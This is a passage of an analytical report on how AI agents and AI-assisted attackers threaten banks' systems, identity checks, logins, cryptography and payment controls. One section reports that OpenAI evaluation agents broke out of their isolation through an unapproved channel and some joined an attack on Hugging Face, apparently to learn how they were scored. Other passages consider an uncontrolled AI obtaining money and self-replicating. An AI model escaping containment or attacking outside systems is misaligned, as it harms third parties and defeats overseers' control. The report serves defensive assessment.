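*0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 0.5%*

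If one attempt in 200 succeeded and each cost $168, the average computing cost of a theft would be $33,600. That is trivial compared with what a bank holds, so cost alone would not deter an attacker. But the attacker can't try 200 times at the same bank, because a detected attempt alerts its staff. The attacker could instead try once at each of 200 banks, which is one reason cheap attacks are a problem for the whole system as well as for each bank. An assessor should therefore spend more effort on the chances of entry and detection than on the price of the AI.

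The estimates also assume that someone has an account with an AI company and can pay the bill. In the uncontrolled-AI scenario, the AI would have to obtain money itself and perhaps pass identity checks. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, which tests for early signs that a model could replicate on its own. Every model in the table of range results came out after that, so the original RepliBench scores are out of date. Anyone assessing this scenario should look for results on current models, with separate scores for getting money and passing identity checks, because an average could hide failure at a step that a bank controls.

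### Attacks on real systems in 2026

The clearest case of AI agents entering a real system without permission happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved.

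METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. That goal involves neither money nor customers' identities, so the incident is weak evidence about theft. It is stronger evidence about containment, because agents in a test run by a leading AI company reached an outside organisation's systems. A bank that tests AI agents against its own defences faces a similar danger and should check that the agents cannot reach live accounts.

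In late November, an attack disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and benefits in Britain. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the "speed and nature of the activity" indicated the use of AI tools, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that this is not a completed forensic finding. The government had not said who was responsible or which tools they used. Even if the attackers used AI tools, people may have directed every stage.

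Regular benefit payments continued. The department said there was no evidence that customer data had been lost, but investigators were still checking whether anyone had accessed or removed information. The most visible harm came from the department taking several services offline as a precaution, some for more than 48 hours. It also assigned 600 extra staff to its telephone lines. A similar shutdown at a bank would cut customers off from their accounts.

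The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions other recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission. According to IBTimes UK, the NCSC has seen a marked rise since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that connects an AI model to ordinary hacking tools so the model can plan steps, examine the results and adapt. Some of these attacks interrupted services or gave intruders a foothold. The NCSC said the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lack, though the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

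Intruders also usually use familiar weaknesses to get the initial access that AISI assumes in its ranges. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports NCSC figures for the year to August 2026, in which 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing systems, deceptive messages, misuse of genuine accounts, or flaws in remote-access services. Deceptive messages and account misuse need no software flaw, so a bank could fix every known flaw and still let an intruder in through a stolen login.

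The claim that an AI could alter a bank's core ledger is inferred from its success on other networks. None of AISI's three ranges simulated such a ledger, and neither the Hugging Face nor the DWP attack involved one. The inference is reasonable for the early stages of an intrusion, since banks also use Windows and common directory software, but much weaker for the last stage. The intruder would then have to understand the bank's own ledger software and make false entries that go undetected in the daily comparison with other records, and AISI's ranges test neither skill.

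### The shrinking time to install a fix

Many intrusions depend on a software flaw that the victim has not yet fixed. Before AI could find and exploit flaws, defenders usually had some time to fix them. A researcher who discovered a serious flaw reported it privately to the software's maker, which often had up to 90 days to prepare a fix, or patch. Even after the flaw became public, attackers needed time and skill to turn it into a working attack on a particular organisation.

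Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the software before and after to find the vulnerable code, then attack anyone who has not installed the patch. The ESRB says that frontier models can reportedly do all of this in much less than a day. The period between the first use of a flaw and its widespread, automated use shrinks from weeks to hours, but banks can't install patches any faster than before.

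A bank's exposure is the difference between the two:

*time exposed = time to install the patch − time until a working attack exists*

In a hypothetical case, a bank needs five days to test and install a patch. If attackers need three weeks to build an attack from the patch, the bank installs it before the attack is ready. If an AI needs only eight hours, the same bank is exposed for four days and 16 hours.

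Banks have good reasons for being slow to fix security flaws. Their systems have to run almost without interruption, and regulation requires banks to test changes and assess the risks before making them. Some also rely on suppliers or volunteer projects to write the patch, and on old systems whose designers gave little thought to security. Banks usually assess each flaw separately and fix the most dangerous first. The ESRB warns that a large number of serious flaws could overwhelm this method, and that an AI can combine several minor flaws, which a bank would have left for later, into a serious attack.

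A surge in serious software flaws may have begun. Aldasoro and colleagues count the published flaws that score at least 9 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. There were about seven a day from 2018 to 2021, ten a day from 2022 to 2025, and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. They caution that the count also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws, but banks have to deal with the flaws whatever the reason for the increase. A hypothetical bank that can assess 12 a day would keep up if ten arrived each day, but if 20 arrived, its backlog would grow by eight a day and reach 240 in a month.

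Patching faster has its own dangers, because a hurried change can break the system it was meant to protect. The ESRB cites estimates that the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion. A bank can compare the two risks directly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs £20 million. The expected cost of rushing is

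*0.02 × £20 million = £400,000*

Suppose also that an intrusion would cost £100 million. If attackers are slow and the chance of an intrusion during five days of testing is 0.1%, the expected cost of waiting is £100,000, so the bank should test first. If AI raises that chance to 1%, the expected cost rises to £1 million, and the bank should install the patch at once. But if the bank rushes 20 patches, the chance of at least one outage is about 33%.

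A bank can avoid some of these choices. It can install a patch on a few machines first, or disconnect a vulnerable system from the internet until testing is complete. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours, but it also tells them to expose fewer systems to outsiders and to replace systems they cannot patch. The second part is probably more realistic for a bank with an old ledger system.

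### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

AI can also help defenders find flaws to fix, so its effect on security depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more. The ESRB expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term, but thinks defenders will probably benefit more in the long run. Aldasoro and colleagues say only that the costs "may favour attackers", because a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in.

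Defenders have made progress. Firefox's developers fixed six times as many security flaws each month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as they had before. When AISI used several models to examine its own systems, each model found something worth fixing, so a bank does not need the most advanced model to benefit.

Fixing flaws reduces the risk, but not in proportion to the number fixed. In a hypothetical example, a system has 100 hidden flaws, and an attacker's AI has a 5% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds at least one is over 99%. If the defender removes 90 of the flaws, that chance falls to 40%, a reduction of only about 60%. If a better model then has a 20% chance of finding each of the ten that remain, the chance that it finds at least one is 89%. Defenders therefore have to remove flaws faster than attackers' tools improve and faster than programmers add new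 ones.

Firefox is also a favourable case for defenders. Its makers control the code and can send an update straight to most users. A bank may have to wait for a supplier to issue a patch, then test it alongside dozens of other systems. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the higher rate of fixes will last. It could fall because few flaws are left, or because the models have stopped finding those that remain.

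The incentives to look for flaws are weak too. Suppose 50 banks use the same free component. A hidden flaw in it would cost each bank £100,000 on average, and finding it would cost £1 million. The search would save the banks £5 million in total, but no single bank would pay for it. Aldasoro and colleagues argue for coordinated scanning and information-sharing for this reason. They also want defenders to get access to new models before attackers do, so that they can remove flaws while few others can find them. This head start is useful only if banks install the patches before it ends. They would have four to six months, based on Haigh's estimate of how far open models lag behind the best ones.

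I think the ESRB is probably right about the near term for institutions that depend on old software and slow suppliers. Its claim is less convincing for a large bank that controls its own code, has early access to the best models and can install an urgent patch within a day. Such a bank may already be harder to break into than it was before these models existed, while a smaller competitor has become easier to break into. Official sector-wide averages would hide that difference, so an assessor should ask each institution how long it took to install its last ten critical patches and how many of them caused an outage.

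## Checking the safeguards on logins and identity

Fixing software flaws does not stop an intruder who opens an account under a false name or logs in as a real customer. Banks guard against this with identity proofing, authentication and account recovery procedures for customers who have lost a credential. AI has weakened the checks on new accounts more than it has weakened the best login methods, but many customers don't use those methods, and an intruder can often bypass them.

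### Opening an account

Someone who opens an account remotely usually photographs an identity document, takes a selfie and enters details that the bank compares with outside records.

In the document check, software examines the fonts, layout and security features in the photograph, so a generated image only has to look right to pass. In 2024, a reporter for the news site 404 Media passed the identity check at the crypto exchange OKX using OnlyFake, a service that sold images of fake documents for $15. The chip in a modern passport is much harder to fake because the issuing state digitally signs its data, and an AI cannot produce a valid signature by imitating a passport's appearance. A bank's app can read the chip through the customer's phone.

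The bank uses the selfie to check whether the applicant is the person in the document. Software compares the face with the document's photo and then runs a liveness check, which looks for signs that a living person is present. An attacker can hold a photograph, a mask or a screen in front of the camera. An injection attack skips the camera and feeds a generated video directly into the app. A liveness check that looks for the glare of a screen will miss an injected video, so the bank also needs evidence that the video came from a real camera. Hong Kong police said a gang used eight stolen identity cards to apply for 90 loans and 54 bank accounts, and fooled facial recognition with deepfakes at least 20 times.

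Database matching compares the applicant's name, date of birth, address and identity number with credit files or government records. A match shows that such a person exists, but not that the applicant is that person. Breaches at identity-checking companies give criminals the details needed to pass this check. Criminals can also combine a real identity number with an invented name, and their earlier credit applications under that identity may create a matching credit record.

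It is unclear how often deepfakes beat these checks. Wagman (2026) says in *The Mythos meeting focused on the wrong AI risk to banks* that deepfakes can defeat biometric checks and that banks' monitoring rules are designed to catch human fraudsters. She chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering, but her article is an opinion piece and gives no success rate. Entrust, which sells identity checks, counted one deepfake attempt every five minutes in 2024, or about 105,000 over the year. That figure reveals little about a bank's exposure without the total number of checks or the number of successful attempts. An assessor should ask the bank what share of fakes made with current tools got through its own tests.

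Even a low pass rate can be enough for an attacker who automates the attempts. If each attempt costs $15 and 1 in 200 succeeds (an invented rate), a fraudulent account costs $3,000 on average. If a better generator raises the rate to 1 in 20, the cost falls to $300. Limits on repeated attempts from one device or with one face therefore matter as much as the accuracy of each check.

### What the NIST guidelines require

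The most detailed public standard for these checks is SP 800-63-4, the digital identity guidelines that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2025. They apply to federal agencies' online services. Banks have their own legal duties to identify customers, but many of their suppliers build products to meet NIST's assurance levels.

The guidelines set three levels of identity proofing. At the lowest level, the provider uses limited evidence to confirm that the claimed person exists. The middle level requires stronger evidence and a stronger link between that evidence and the applicant. The applicant can complete it remotely, and some routes don't require a face scan. At the highest level, a trained member of staff must attend the session and the provider must collect a biometric, such as a photograph or fingerprint.

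The 2025 version also addresses generated media by requiring providers that check people remotely to use technical controls against injected video and to analyse submitted images for signs of forgery. The rules can't guarantee that these defences will catch media from future generators.

NIST also requires face-matching software to accept the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 comparisons. That rate applies to impostors who use their own faces. It doesn't cover a video made to look like the victim, which the software may correctly judge to be a good match, so a bank's false-match rate is not evidence that it can stop deepfakes.

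### Logging in

Most bank logins combine a password with something else. The methods differ in which kinds of theft they resist.

| Method | Password from an old breach | Fake website that relays the login | Hijacked phone number | Malware that copies a logged-in session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password alone | Fails if the customer still uses it | Fails | Not affected, unless the number can reset the password | Fails |
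| Password and text-message code | Resists | Fails | Fails if the thief also has the password | Fails |
| Password and approval in an app | Resists | Often fails, because the customer expects the request | Usually resists | Fails |
| Password and device recognition | Usually resists | Partly resists, because the thief's device is new | Resists | Often fails |
| Passkey | Resists | Resists | Resists | Fails |

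A fake website can defeat a text-message code by getting the customer to enter her password and code there. The site passes both to the real bank within seconds, and the criminal is logged in. Approving a login in an app has the same weakness, although she may notice the fraud if the app shows where the login comes from.

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The customer's device or password manager holds the private key, and the bank holds the matching public key. At login, the bank sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the bank checks the signature. The device will use the passkey only on the website it was created for, so a fake copy of the bank's page gets nothing useful, even if AI has improved the wording of the message that led the customer there.

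No method in the table protects a session after login, so a thief who steals a session cookie may not need a password or passkey. Banks can limit the damage by ending sessions quickly, tying them to one device and asking for the passkey again before a payment.

The best recent adoption figures come from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. In October 2025, it published data from nine large companies, including Amazon, Google and PayPal. Passkeys were available for 93% of their accounts, 36% of accounts had one, and 26% of logins used one. These companies were early adopters, so adoption at banks is probably lower. An assessor should ask a bank what share of logins use a passkey and what share of accounts a thief could still enter with a password and a text code. The second figure should include accounts that have a passkey but keep the old login as a backup.

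Some regulators have acted against the weaker methods. In 2024, Singapore told its major banks to stop using one-time codes for logins by customers who had a digital token on their phone. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates set a March 2026 deadline for ending codes sent by text or email. NIST still allows text codes but classifies them as restricted, and it requires services at its middle level of login security to offer a method that resists fake websites.

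### Getting back in after losing a credential

An account is only as secure as its easiest reset route, and probabilities show how much each route adds to the risk. If the routes are independent,

*chance of entry = 1 − (chance that every route holds)*

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of beating a customer's passkey, a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through an e-mail reset and a 1 in 200 chance of persuading the call centre to grant access. An attacker who tries all three has about a 0.6% chance of getting in, mostly through the call centre. Making the passkey ten times stronger would barely change that chance, while halving the call centre's error rate would cut it to about 0.35%.

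Generated voices are also most useful to attackers in call centres. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity, even though AI had defeated this method. But a caller may not need a cloned voice. The American manufacturer Clorox alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that its help-desk contractor, Cognizant, had reset passwords for a hacker without asking for proof of identity. Clorox put the damage from the 2023 attack at about $380 million. Cognizant disputed the claim.

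NIST's remedy is to make account recovery about as demanding as the login it replaces. For an account at NIST's middle assurance level, the customer can present two recovery codes obtained in different ways, present one code plus a login method she still has, or repeat identity proofing. The provider must also notify her of the recovery, which helps if the notice goes somewhere the thief does not control. If repeating identity proofing means repeating a selfie check, a deepfake that could open a new account could also take over an existing one.

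A bank can reduce the damage from a fraudulent login reset by restricting payments for a day or two afterward. The delay gives the real customer time to object, but it can leave someone who has just lost her phone unable to pay her rent. Account recovery checks that are too strict also shut out people who have no second device or current identity document.

### How many stolen logins are usable

Headlines about stolen credentials usually give the number of records. In June 2025, Cybernews reported finding 16 billion login records in 30 datasets. Much of the data came from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and cookies from infected computers. The records did not come from a single new breach, and because the datasets overlapped, the number of people affected was unknown.

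Counts of leaked records can shrink sharply once repeats are removed. In October 2025, Have I Been Pwned, a service that lets people check whether their details have leaked, added data that the security company Synthient had collected from criminal channels. The billions of records contained 183 million different e-mail addresses, of which 91% were already in the service's database and about 16 million were new. The number of new addresses is not an exact count of new logins, because an old address can appear with a new password.

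A smaller collection from January 2026 was more directly relevant to finance. The researcher Jeremiah Fowler found an unprotected database of 149 million logins, including about 48 million for Gmail and 420,000 for the crypto exchange Binance. The Gmail logins could be more dangerous, because someone who controls an email account can often use it to reset the passwords of other accounts.

To estimate usable logins, an assessor can remove the records that would not work. An invented example starts with 10 billion records:

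| Step | Share kept | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 10% | 1 billion |
| Keep logins for the banks being assessed | 2% | 20 million |
| Keep passwords that still work | 10% | 2 million |
| Keep accounts with no effective second check | 5% | 100,000 |

The estimate is one usable login for every 100,000 records in the headline figure, but 100,000 compromised accounts would still be a serious problem. The estimate depends heavily on the last two rows, which only the banks can measure. They can test leaked passwords against their own customers' logins before criminals do.

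People also reuse passwords, so a password leaked from another site may work for a bank account. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that only 49% of a typical user's passwords were distinct, and that attackers got in with stolen credentials in 22% of the breaches it examined.

Reported thefts are far fewer than leaked records. The FBI received more than 5,100 complaints about account takeover between January and November 2025, with losses above $262 million, or roughly $51,000 each. Many victims never complain to the FBI, so the true number of thefts is higher. In many of the reported cases, the criminals did not need a leaked password because they posed as bank staff and persuaded customers to reveal their logins and codes.

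Fresh data is far more valuable to a thief than old data, because a cookie copied this morning may still open an account, while a password from 2019 probably won't. Poorly secured AI assistants are a new source of fresh credentials. *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that outsiders who reach the exposed control page of an assistant called OpenClaw can read every credential it uses.

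### When two checks amount to one

Banks often add a second check on the assumption that it multiplies their protection. It does so only if the two can fail separately:

*chance of passing both = chance of passing the first × chance of passing the second after passing the first*

Suppose a login requires two checks, each of which wrongly passes 1 in 100 false attempts. If the checks are independent, an intruder gets past both in about 100 of every million attempts. But if one check is a code sent by text and the other is an automated call to the same phone number, an intruder who has hijacked the number will pass the first and almost always the second. If intruders who pass the first check also pass the second 95% of the time, about 9,500 of every million false attempts succeed.

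Generative AI can make identity checks that used to be separate fail together. A criminal once needed a forger for the identity document and a lookalike for the selfie, but one set of tools can now fake both the document and the selfie from the same stolen photograph. Checks can also fail together when they rely on the same phone, which may hold a customer's banking app, text messages, e-mail and passkeys. An assessor should record the device, phone number, supplier and database behind each check, and treat checks that share any of these as a single check until tests show otherwise.

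Adding checks also turns away more genuine customers. If each of two checks wrongly rejects 3% of them, and the errors are independent, about 6% fail at least one. Replacing a weak check is therefore often better than adding another.

### The EasyEquities incident

In November 2026, an intrusion at EasyEquities, a South African investment platform, showed that doubts about a login system can take a platform offline for days even if no money is taken. Purple Group, which owns EasyEquities, found unauthorised access on 25 November and closed the route the attacker had used. It took the platform offline the next day and began restoring access on 2 December.

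Two days after the shutdown, the company said that it had not lost control of its systems and that nobody had encrypted its data, according to ITWeb's *Purple Group takes EasyEquities offline after incident*. It kept customers out as a precaution. ITWeb's *EasyEquities back online after cyber scare* reports that the attack potentially affected about 0.015% of 3.2 million registered accounts, or roughly 480, and that no assets left the platform. The Citizen's *EasyEquities chooses 'secure restore over a fast one'* (2026) gives the company's estimate from a day earlier, which was twice as high. Based on the lower figure, the shutdown locked out about 2,700 active clients for every account the attacker looked up or targeted.

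The attacker entered through an access point the company had left exposed to the internet, then moved between systems, according to Head Topics' *EasyEquities Cyber Attack Forensics Delayed by Insurer Protocols*, a summary of the company's briefing on 3 December. Stronger customer passwords would not have closed that route. The company still had to rebuild its login service, because intruders who have copied its keys might be able to give themselves valid access. It also planned to require customers to set up two-factor authentication when they returned.

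Replacing the keys took much of the week. Every connection to a partner's app needed a new key, and the company had replaced 83% of them by the afternoon of 1 December. The chief executive, Charles Savage, called the complexity of this work a blind spot, and executives said their insurers' rules had delayed the forensic investigation. While the platform was down, clients could trade by phone or e-mail after an identity check. Emergency channels like these deserve the same scrutiny as password resets, since an attacker could cause a shutdown in order to use them.

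Nobody has established that AI was involved. According to Head Topics, Savage said that no human being could have carried out the attack alone, but Savage is an executive of the company that was breached. Ordinary scripts also work faster than any person and could look up about 500 accounts without AI. The Citizen calls the attacker a "rogue agent" but gives no evidence that it was an AI agent. The company said in late November that it did not know who was responsible, according to The Citizen's *EasyEquities remains offline as it rules out ransomware attack*.

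The November attack followed a September breach at RelyComply, which verifies identities for EasyEquities and other South African firms. EasyEquities says the two are unrelated, according to The Rio Times' *EasyEquities Offline After Security Scare* (2026). Stolen personal details can still make these customers easier to impersonate, and EasyEquities warned its clients of this after the attack.

### Proposals to mark who is acting

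If software can imitate a customer's face, voice and writing, a website might ask for cryptographic proof that a person is present. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues developed this idea in *Personhood credentials* (2024). A trusted issuer, such as a government, would give a credential to someone after checking that they are a real person and don't already have one from that issuer. The holder could then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing their name.

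The design requires an issuer to give each person only one credential, so that one criminal cannot obtain a thousand. The credential must also produce a different pseudonym at each website, so that neither the websites nor the issuer can connect a person's activities. Adler and colleagues rely on two things they believe AI cannot do: appear in person as a convincing human, and break modern cryptography.

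Such a credential would add little when a bank opens an account, because the law requires the bank to know who the customer is, not just that she is human. It would be more useful at e-mail providers and other services where criminals create accounts in bulk. It would also do little against anyone who pays people for the use of their credentials, as gangs already do with mule accounts. But each credential would require a new person, which would make a large operation slower and more expensive.

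Privacy critics doubt that the pseudonyms would keep people anonymous under coercion. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2025 that a limit of one identity per person could weaken anonymity even with strong cryptography, because a government or employer could force people to reveal everything attached to that identity. He preferred a system with many issuers. That protects people from any single issuer, but it also lets one person collect several credentials, which weakens the limit.

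Exclusion is a more immediate problem. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. If banks, shops and e-mail services all required a personhood credential, someone whose application failed could lose access to all of them at once. Adler and colleagues acknowledge the risks to equal access and the power that issuers would gain. A bank should therefore offer customers another way to prove who they are, but this will be the weakest route unless it is equally hard to abuse.

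Another safeguard would be to give agents registered identities. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose that an agent present three linked tokens, one identifying the user, one identifying the agent and one stating what the user has allowed the agent to do. A bank could then distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's, refuse requests the customer hasn't authorized and block a faulty agent without locking the customer's account.

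Criminals would not register their agents, so the scheme can help only if banks treat unregistered software with suspicion, but they can't reliably detect such software. Registration also can't show whether a malicious web page has hijacked a legitimate agent. A central register could record which agents each person uses and when, and high fees could keep small developers out. These objections apply less to limited payment tokens issued by the bank itself, which seem worth adopting first because they need no international register.

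### What would fail if digital signatures did

Passkeys, passport chips and personhood credentials all depend on digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The security of RSA-2048, a common method, depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers whose product is a particular 617-digit number, as PYMNTS's *AI Math Breakthroughs Put Bank Encryption on Notice* explains.

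In late 2026, British officials warned that this protection might not last. Reports of what Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said on 26 November emphasise quantum computers, which could solve some of these problems far faster than ordinary computers. Milliken and Seers quote the Bank's Financial Stability Report, which calls "an orderly transition to quantum-resistant cryptography" the immediate priority, and report that Bailey wanted more international cooperation on testing AI models. Head Topics' *Bank of England Warns of Quantum Computing and AI Cyber Risks*, a summary of a Daily Mail article, says he described quantum computing as a potentially greater threat than AI. Neither account reports him saying that AI's progress in mathematics could break encryption.

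Katharine Braddick heads the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm. On 1 December, she told members of parliament that decryption had seemed to be a risk from quantum computing but "now it seems it's a risk arising from frontier AI", according to Seers in *UK watchdog urges banks to prepare for AI-driven cryptography risks*. Rumours that an American AI company had cracked RSA-2048 had spread over the preceding weekend. Seers reports that they appear unfounded, and the head of Lloyds Bank said that it saw no immediate security concerns. Braddick's statement gives banks a reason to prepare, but it isn't evidence that anyone can forge a bank's signature today.

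The consequences of a successful break would reach well beyond customers' logins:

| Use of signatures | What a forger might do |
|---|---|
| Website certificates | Impersonate a bank's site, if the forger can also redirect its traffic |
| Software updates | Install malicious software that computers accept as genuine |
| Passkeys | Log in as a customer whose public key the forger has obtained |
| Signed access tokens | Create passes to many accounts at one service |
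| Passport chips | Make a false document that passes the chip check |
| Cryptocurrencies | Move other people's coins, where their public keys are visible |

Banks' ledgers would not change by themselves, and payment limits and staff approval would still work. Authenticator codes based on a shared secret use different mathematics. But a bank would struggle to send customers new secrets online if those customers could no longer be sure they had reached the bank.

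A single discovery might not break every cryptographic method. A fast way to factor large numbers would defeat RSA, but not necessarily the elliptic-curve signatures used in many passkeys and most cryptocurrencies. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would threaten both. Post-quantum cryptography, the planned replacement, rests on problems that researchers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. AI may complicate the move to it. Anthropic said that an algorithm it had developed reduced its confidence in two leading post-quantum standards, which falls short of breaking them but is a reason to avoid relying on one family of methods. NIST has also standardised a signature method that depends only on hash functions, which are older and better understood, though its signatures are much larger.

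How urgently a bank needs to move depends on what it is protecting. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is that data is in danger if

*years needed to change systems + years the data must stay secret > years until someone can break the encryption*

Current guidance calls for banks to move high-priority systems off the old encryption by the end of 2031 and the rest by the end of 2035, about nine years away. A thief can copy encrypted data now and read it later, so if an identity record has to stay secret for ten years after the transition, the old encryption would have to hold for 19 years. A forged login signature is useful only while the bank still accepts that kind of signature, so the old login signatures would have to hold only for the nine years of the transition.

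Those deadlines are based on the assumption that the danger will develop gradually. Outsiders can follow much of the progress in quantum hardware, but an AI could find a mathematical shortcut without warning. Braddick asked banks for contingency plans. The most useful figure in such a plan would be the time the bank needs to change the signature method for logins and software updates in an emergency. EasyEquities took about a week to replace keys and restore its core services, and it didn't have to change the underlying mathematics.

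## Checking the safeguards on payments and estimating the loss

After logging in to a customer's account, an intruder still has to get a payment past the paying bank's checks, send it to an account they control, and move the money out before anyone freezes that account. Banks designed most of their safeguards at these stages for criminals who work on a few accounts at a time, so an assessor needs to know how well each would work against thousands of AI agents at once.

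### Checks before the money leaves

A transfer limit caps what an account can send in one payment or one day. It works even against new kinds of fraud because it does not depend on detecting them. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025) describes a strict version in Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank. Since November 2024, individuals using a device they have not registered can send no more than R$200 per payment and R$1,000 (about $190) per day. An intruder with 100,000 stolen logins and no registered device could therefore take at most R$100 million in a day. The limit can also block genuine payments, such as a deposit on a flat sent from a new phone. It slows a theft but does not cap the total, because AI agents can return every day until somebody notices. Like the limit on a payment token, a transfer limit fails if the intruder can raise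 it.

Payee-name checks compare the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. British banks began using them in 2020, and the euro area made them compulsory in October 2025. The checks catch mistyped account numbers and some fake invoices. They do little against account takeover, because the thief knows the name on the mule account and can enter it. Nicknames and trading names cause false alarms, so customers learn to ignore the warnings. Adding more agents does not weaken this check, since it is automatic and the agents can already pass it.

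Transaction monitoring compares each payment with the customer's habits and with known patterns of fraud. It flags unusual amounts, new recipients and sudden bursts of activity, but fraud is so rare that most alerts are false. Suppose a bank handles 5 million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and its software flags 70% of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the genuine ones. Staff would receive about 25,700 alerts a day, of which 700 would be correct. If one analyst can clear 100 alerts a day, the bank would need about 257 analysts.

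Suppose agents in 100,000 accounts each attempt one payment, and the software flags 80% of them. The 80,000 extra alerts make the queue about four times as long. If the bank releases payments that nobody has reviewed in time, many of the thefts succeed. If it keeps blocking them, about 25,000 genuine payments are stuck in the same queue. An assessor should ask which the bank's software would do, and whether anyone has tested it with a queue that long.

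Agents can also avoid alerts by taking small sums over several weeks. Wagman describes AI-enabled fraud as a continuous leak across millions of transactions, and points out that fraud campaigns cross many institutions, but each institution runs its own controls. A large theft is still hard to hide. If agents are stealing from 20,000 accounts and only one customer in 1,000 notices each day, the bank can expect 20 complaints on the first day. The bank must then recognise that the complaints have a common cause, which is easier if one team sees all of them.

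A delay holds a suspicious payment, or any first payment to a new recipient, for some hours or days. An agent's speed gives it no advantage during that time. As with the delay after a login reset, the real customer has to hear about the payment in time to object, so the delay may not stop an agent that can delete her e-mails. Delaying every first payment also holds up genuine payments, including urgent ones.

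For large sums, a bank or company can require a second person's approval. Juan Pablo Ortega of the payments company Yuno recommends extra verification of this kind in Axios' *AI's threat to your money*. It catches a rogue employee or a single stolen login, but it takes staff time and slows payments. It can fail if both people rely on the same false information, or if agents send so many plausible requests that the approver stops reading them.

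### Checks after the money arrives

The receiving bank must also look for money laundering. Typical warning signs are a new account that suddenly receives large sums, or money that leaves within minutes of arriving. In Brazil, the receiving bank can hold a suspicious Pix payment for up to 72 hours while it investigates. Until September 2025 it could do this only for individuals' accounts, which gave thieves a reason to use business accounts. A false alarm can leave a shopkeeper without a day's takings for up to three days.

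Once a Brazilian bank confirms that a customer took part in a fraud, it must reject that customer's Pix payments, apart from refunds. It also marks the customer in a directory that all Pix participants use. Each mule account may therefore be usable only briefly, so a large theft requires many of them. AI agents make these checks harder to apply by spreading the money over many accounts, so that none receives a sum large enough to stand out.

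Mule accounts are scarcer than stolen passwords. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) cites data from its intelligence unit showing 12,438 disrupted money mules in 2025. The figure excludes mules who escaped notice, but it gives a sense of scale for a plan that requires thousands of them on the same day.

If the money has already arrived, the paying bank can ask for it back, but recalls work poorly for ordinary victims of instant payment fraud. Brazil's Pix refund mechanism recovered an average of 9.3% of the disputed value in 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025). Banks could freeze and return money only from the first account that received it, and thieves quickly moved it on.

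Brazil has since redesigned the mechanism to follow money through several accounts. In the central bank's example, a victim loses 1,000 and the first account is already empty. The system traces later payments and finds 200 in one mule account, 50 in another and 800 in a third. It takes only the 750 still owed from the third account, so the victim recovers the full amount instead of nothing, as under the old rules. Actual recoveries will probably be smaller, because the trail through bank accounts ends when someone withdraws cash or buys cryptocurrency.

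Recalls produce false alarms too. A dishonest buyer can report a genuine purchase as fraud, and the wider tracing can reach honest sellers who were paid with stolen money. Receiving banks have up to seven days to examine each claim, but the freeze has to come first because thousands of agents could empty the accounts long before staff finish.

### Four large thefts

Sums in the table are approximate.

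| Case | Attempted | Left the victim | Recovered or frozen | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | $951 million | $101 million | $35 million | None |
| C&M Software, 2025 | No reliable figure | R$800 million ($152 million) | At least R$160 million, by one victim | None established |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 4% frozen by April 2025 | None established |
| Fideuram, 2026 | €95 million | €95 million | €53 million | Cloned voice, according to unnamed sources |

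In February 2016, hackers who had broken into the network of Bangladesh's central bank used its Swift connection to order 35 payments from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The orders carried valid credentials, so Swift's authentication could not distinguish them from real ones. The New York Fed paid five and held the other 30 for review, partly because the name of a street in Manila happened to match a name on a sanctions list. Another bank queried a $20 million payment to Sri Lanka because the hackers had misspelt "foundation", and that money came back.

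The other $81 million reached accounts under false names at a single Philippine bank, whose money-laundering checks failed. Bangladesh Bank's requests to stop the payments arrived on a public holiday, and most of the money went on to casinos. Bangladesh later recovered about $15 million. The controls that worked did so partly by luck, and one depended on a spelling mistake that a language model would be unlikely to make.

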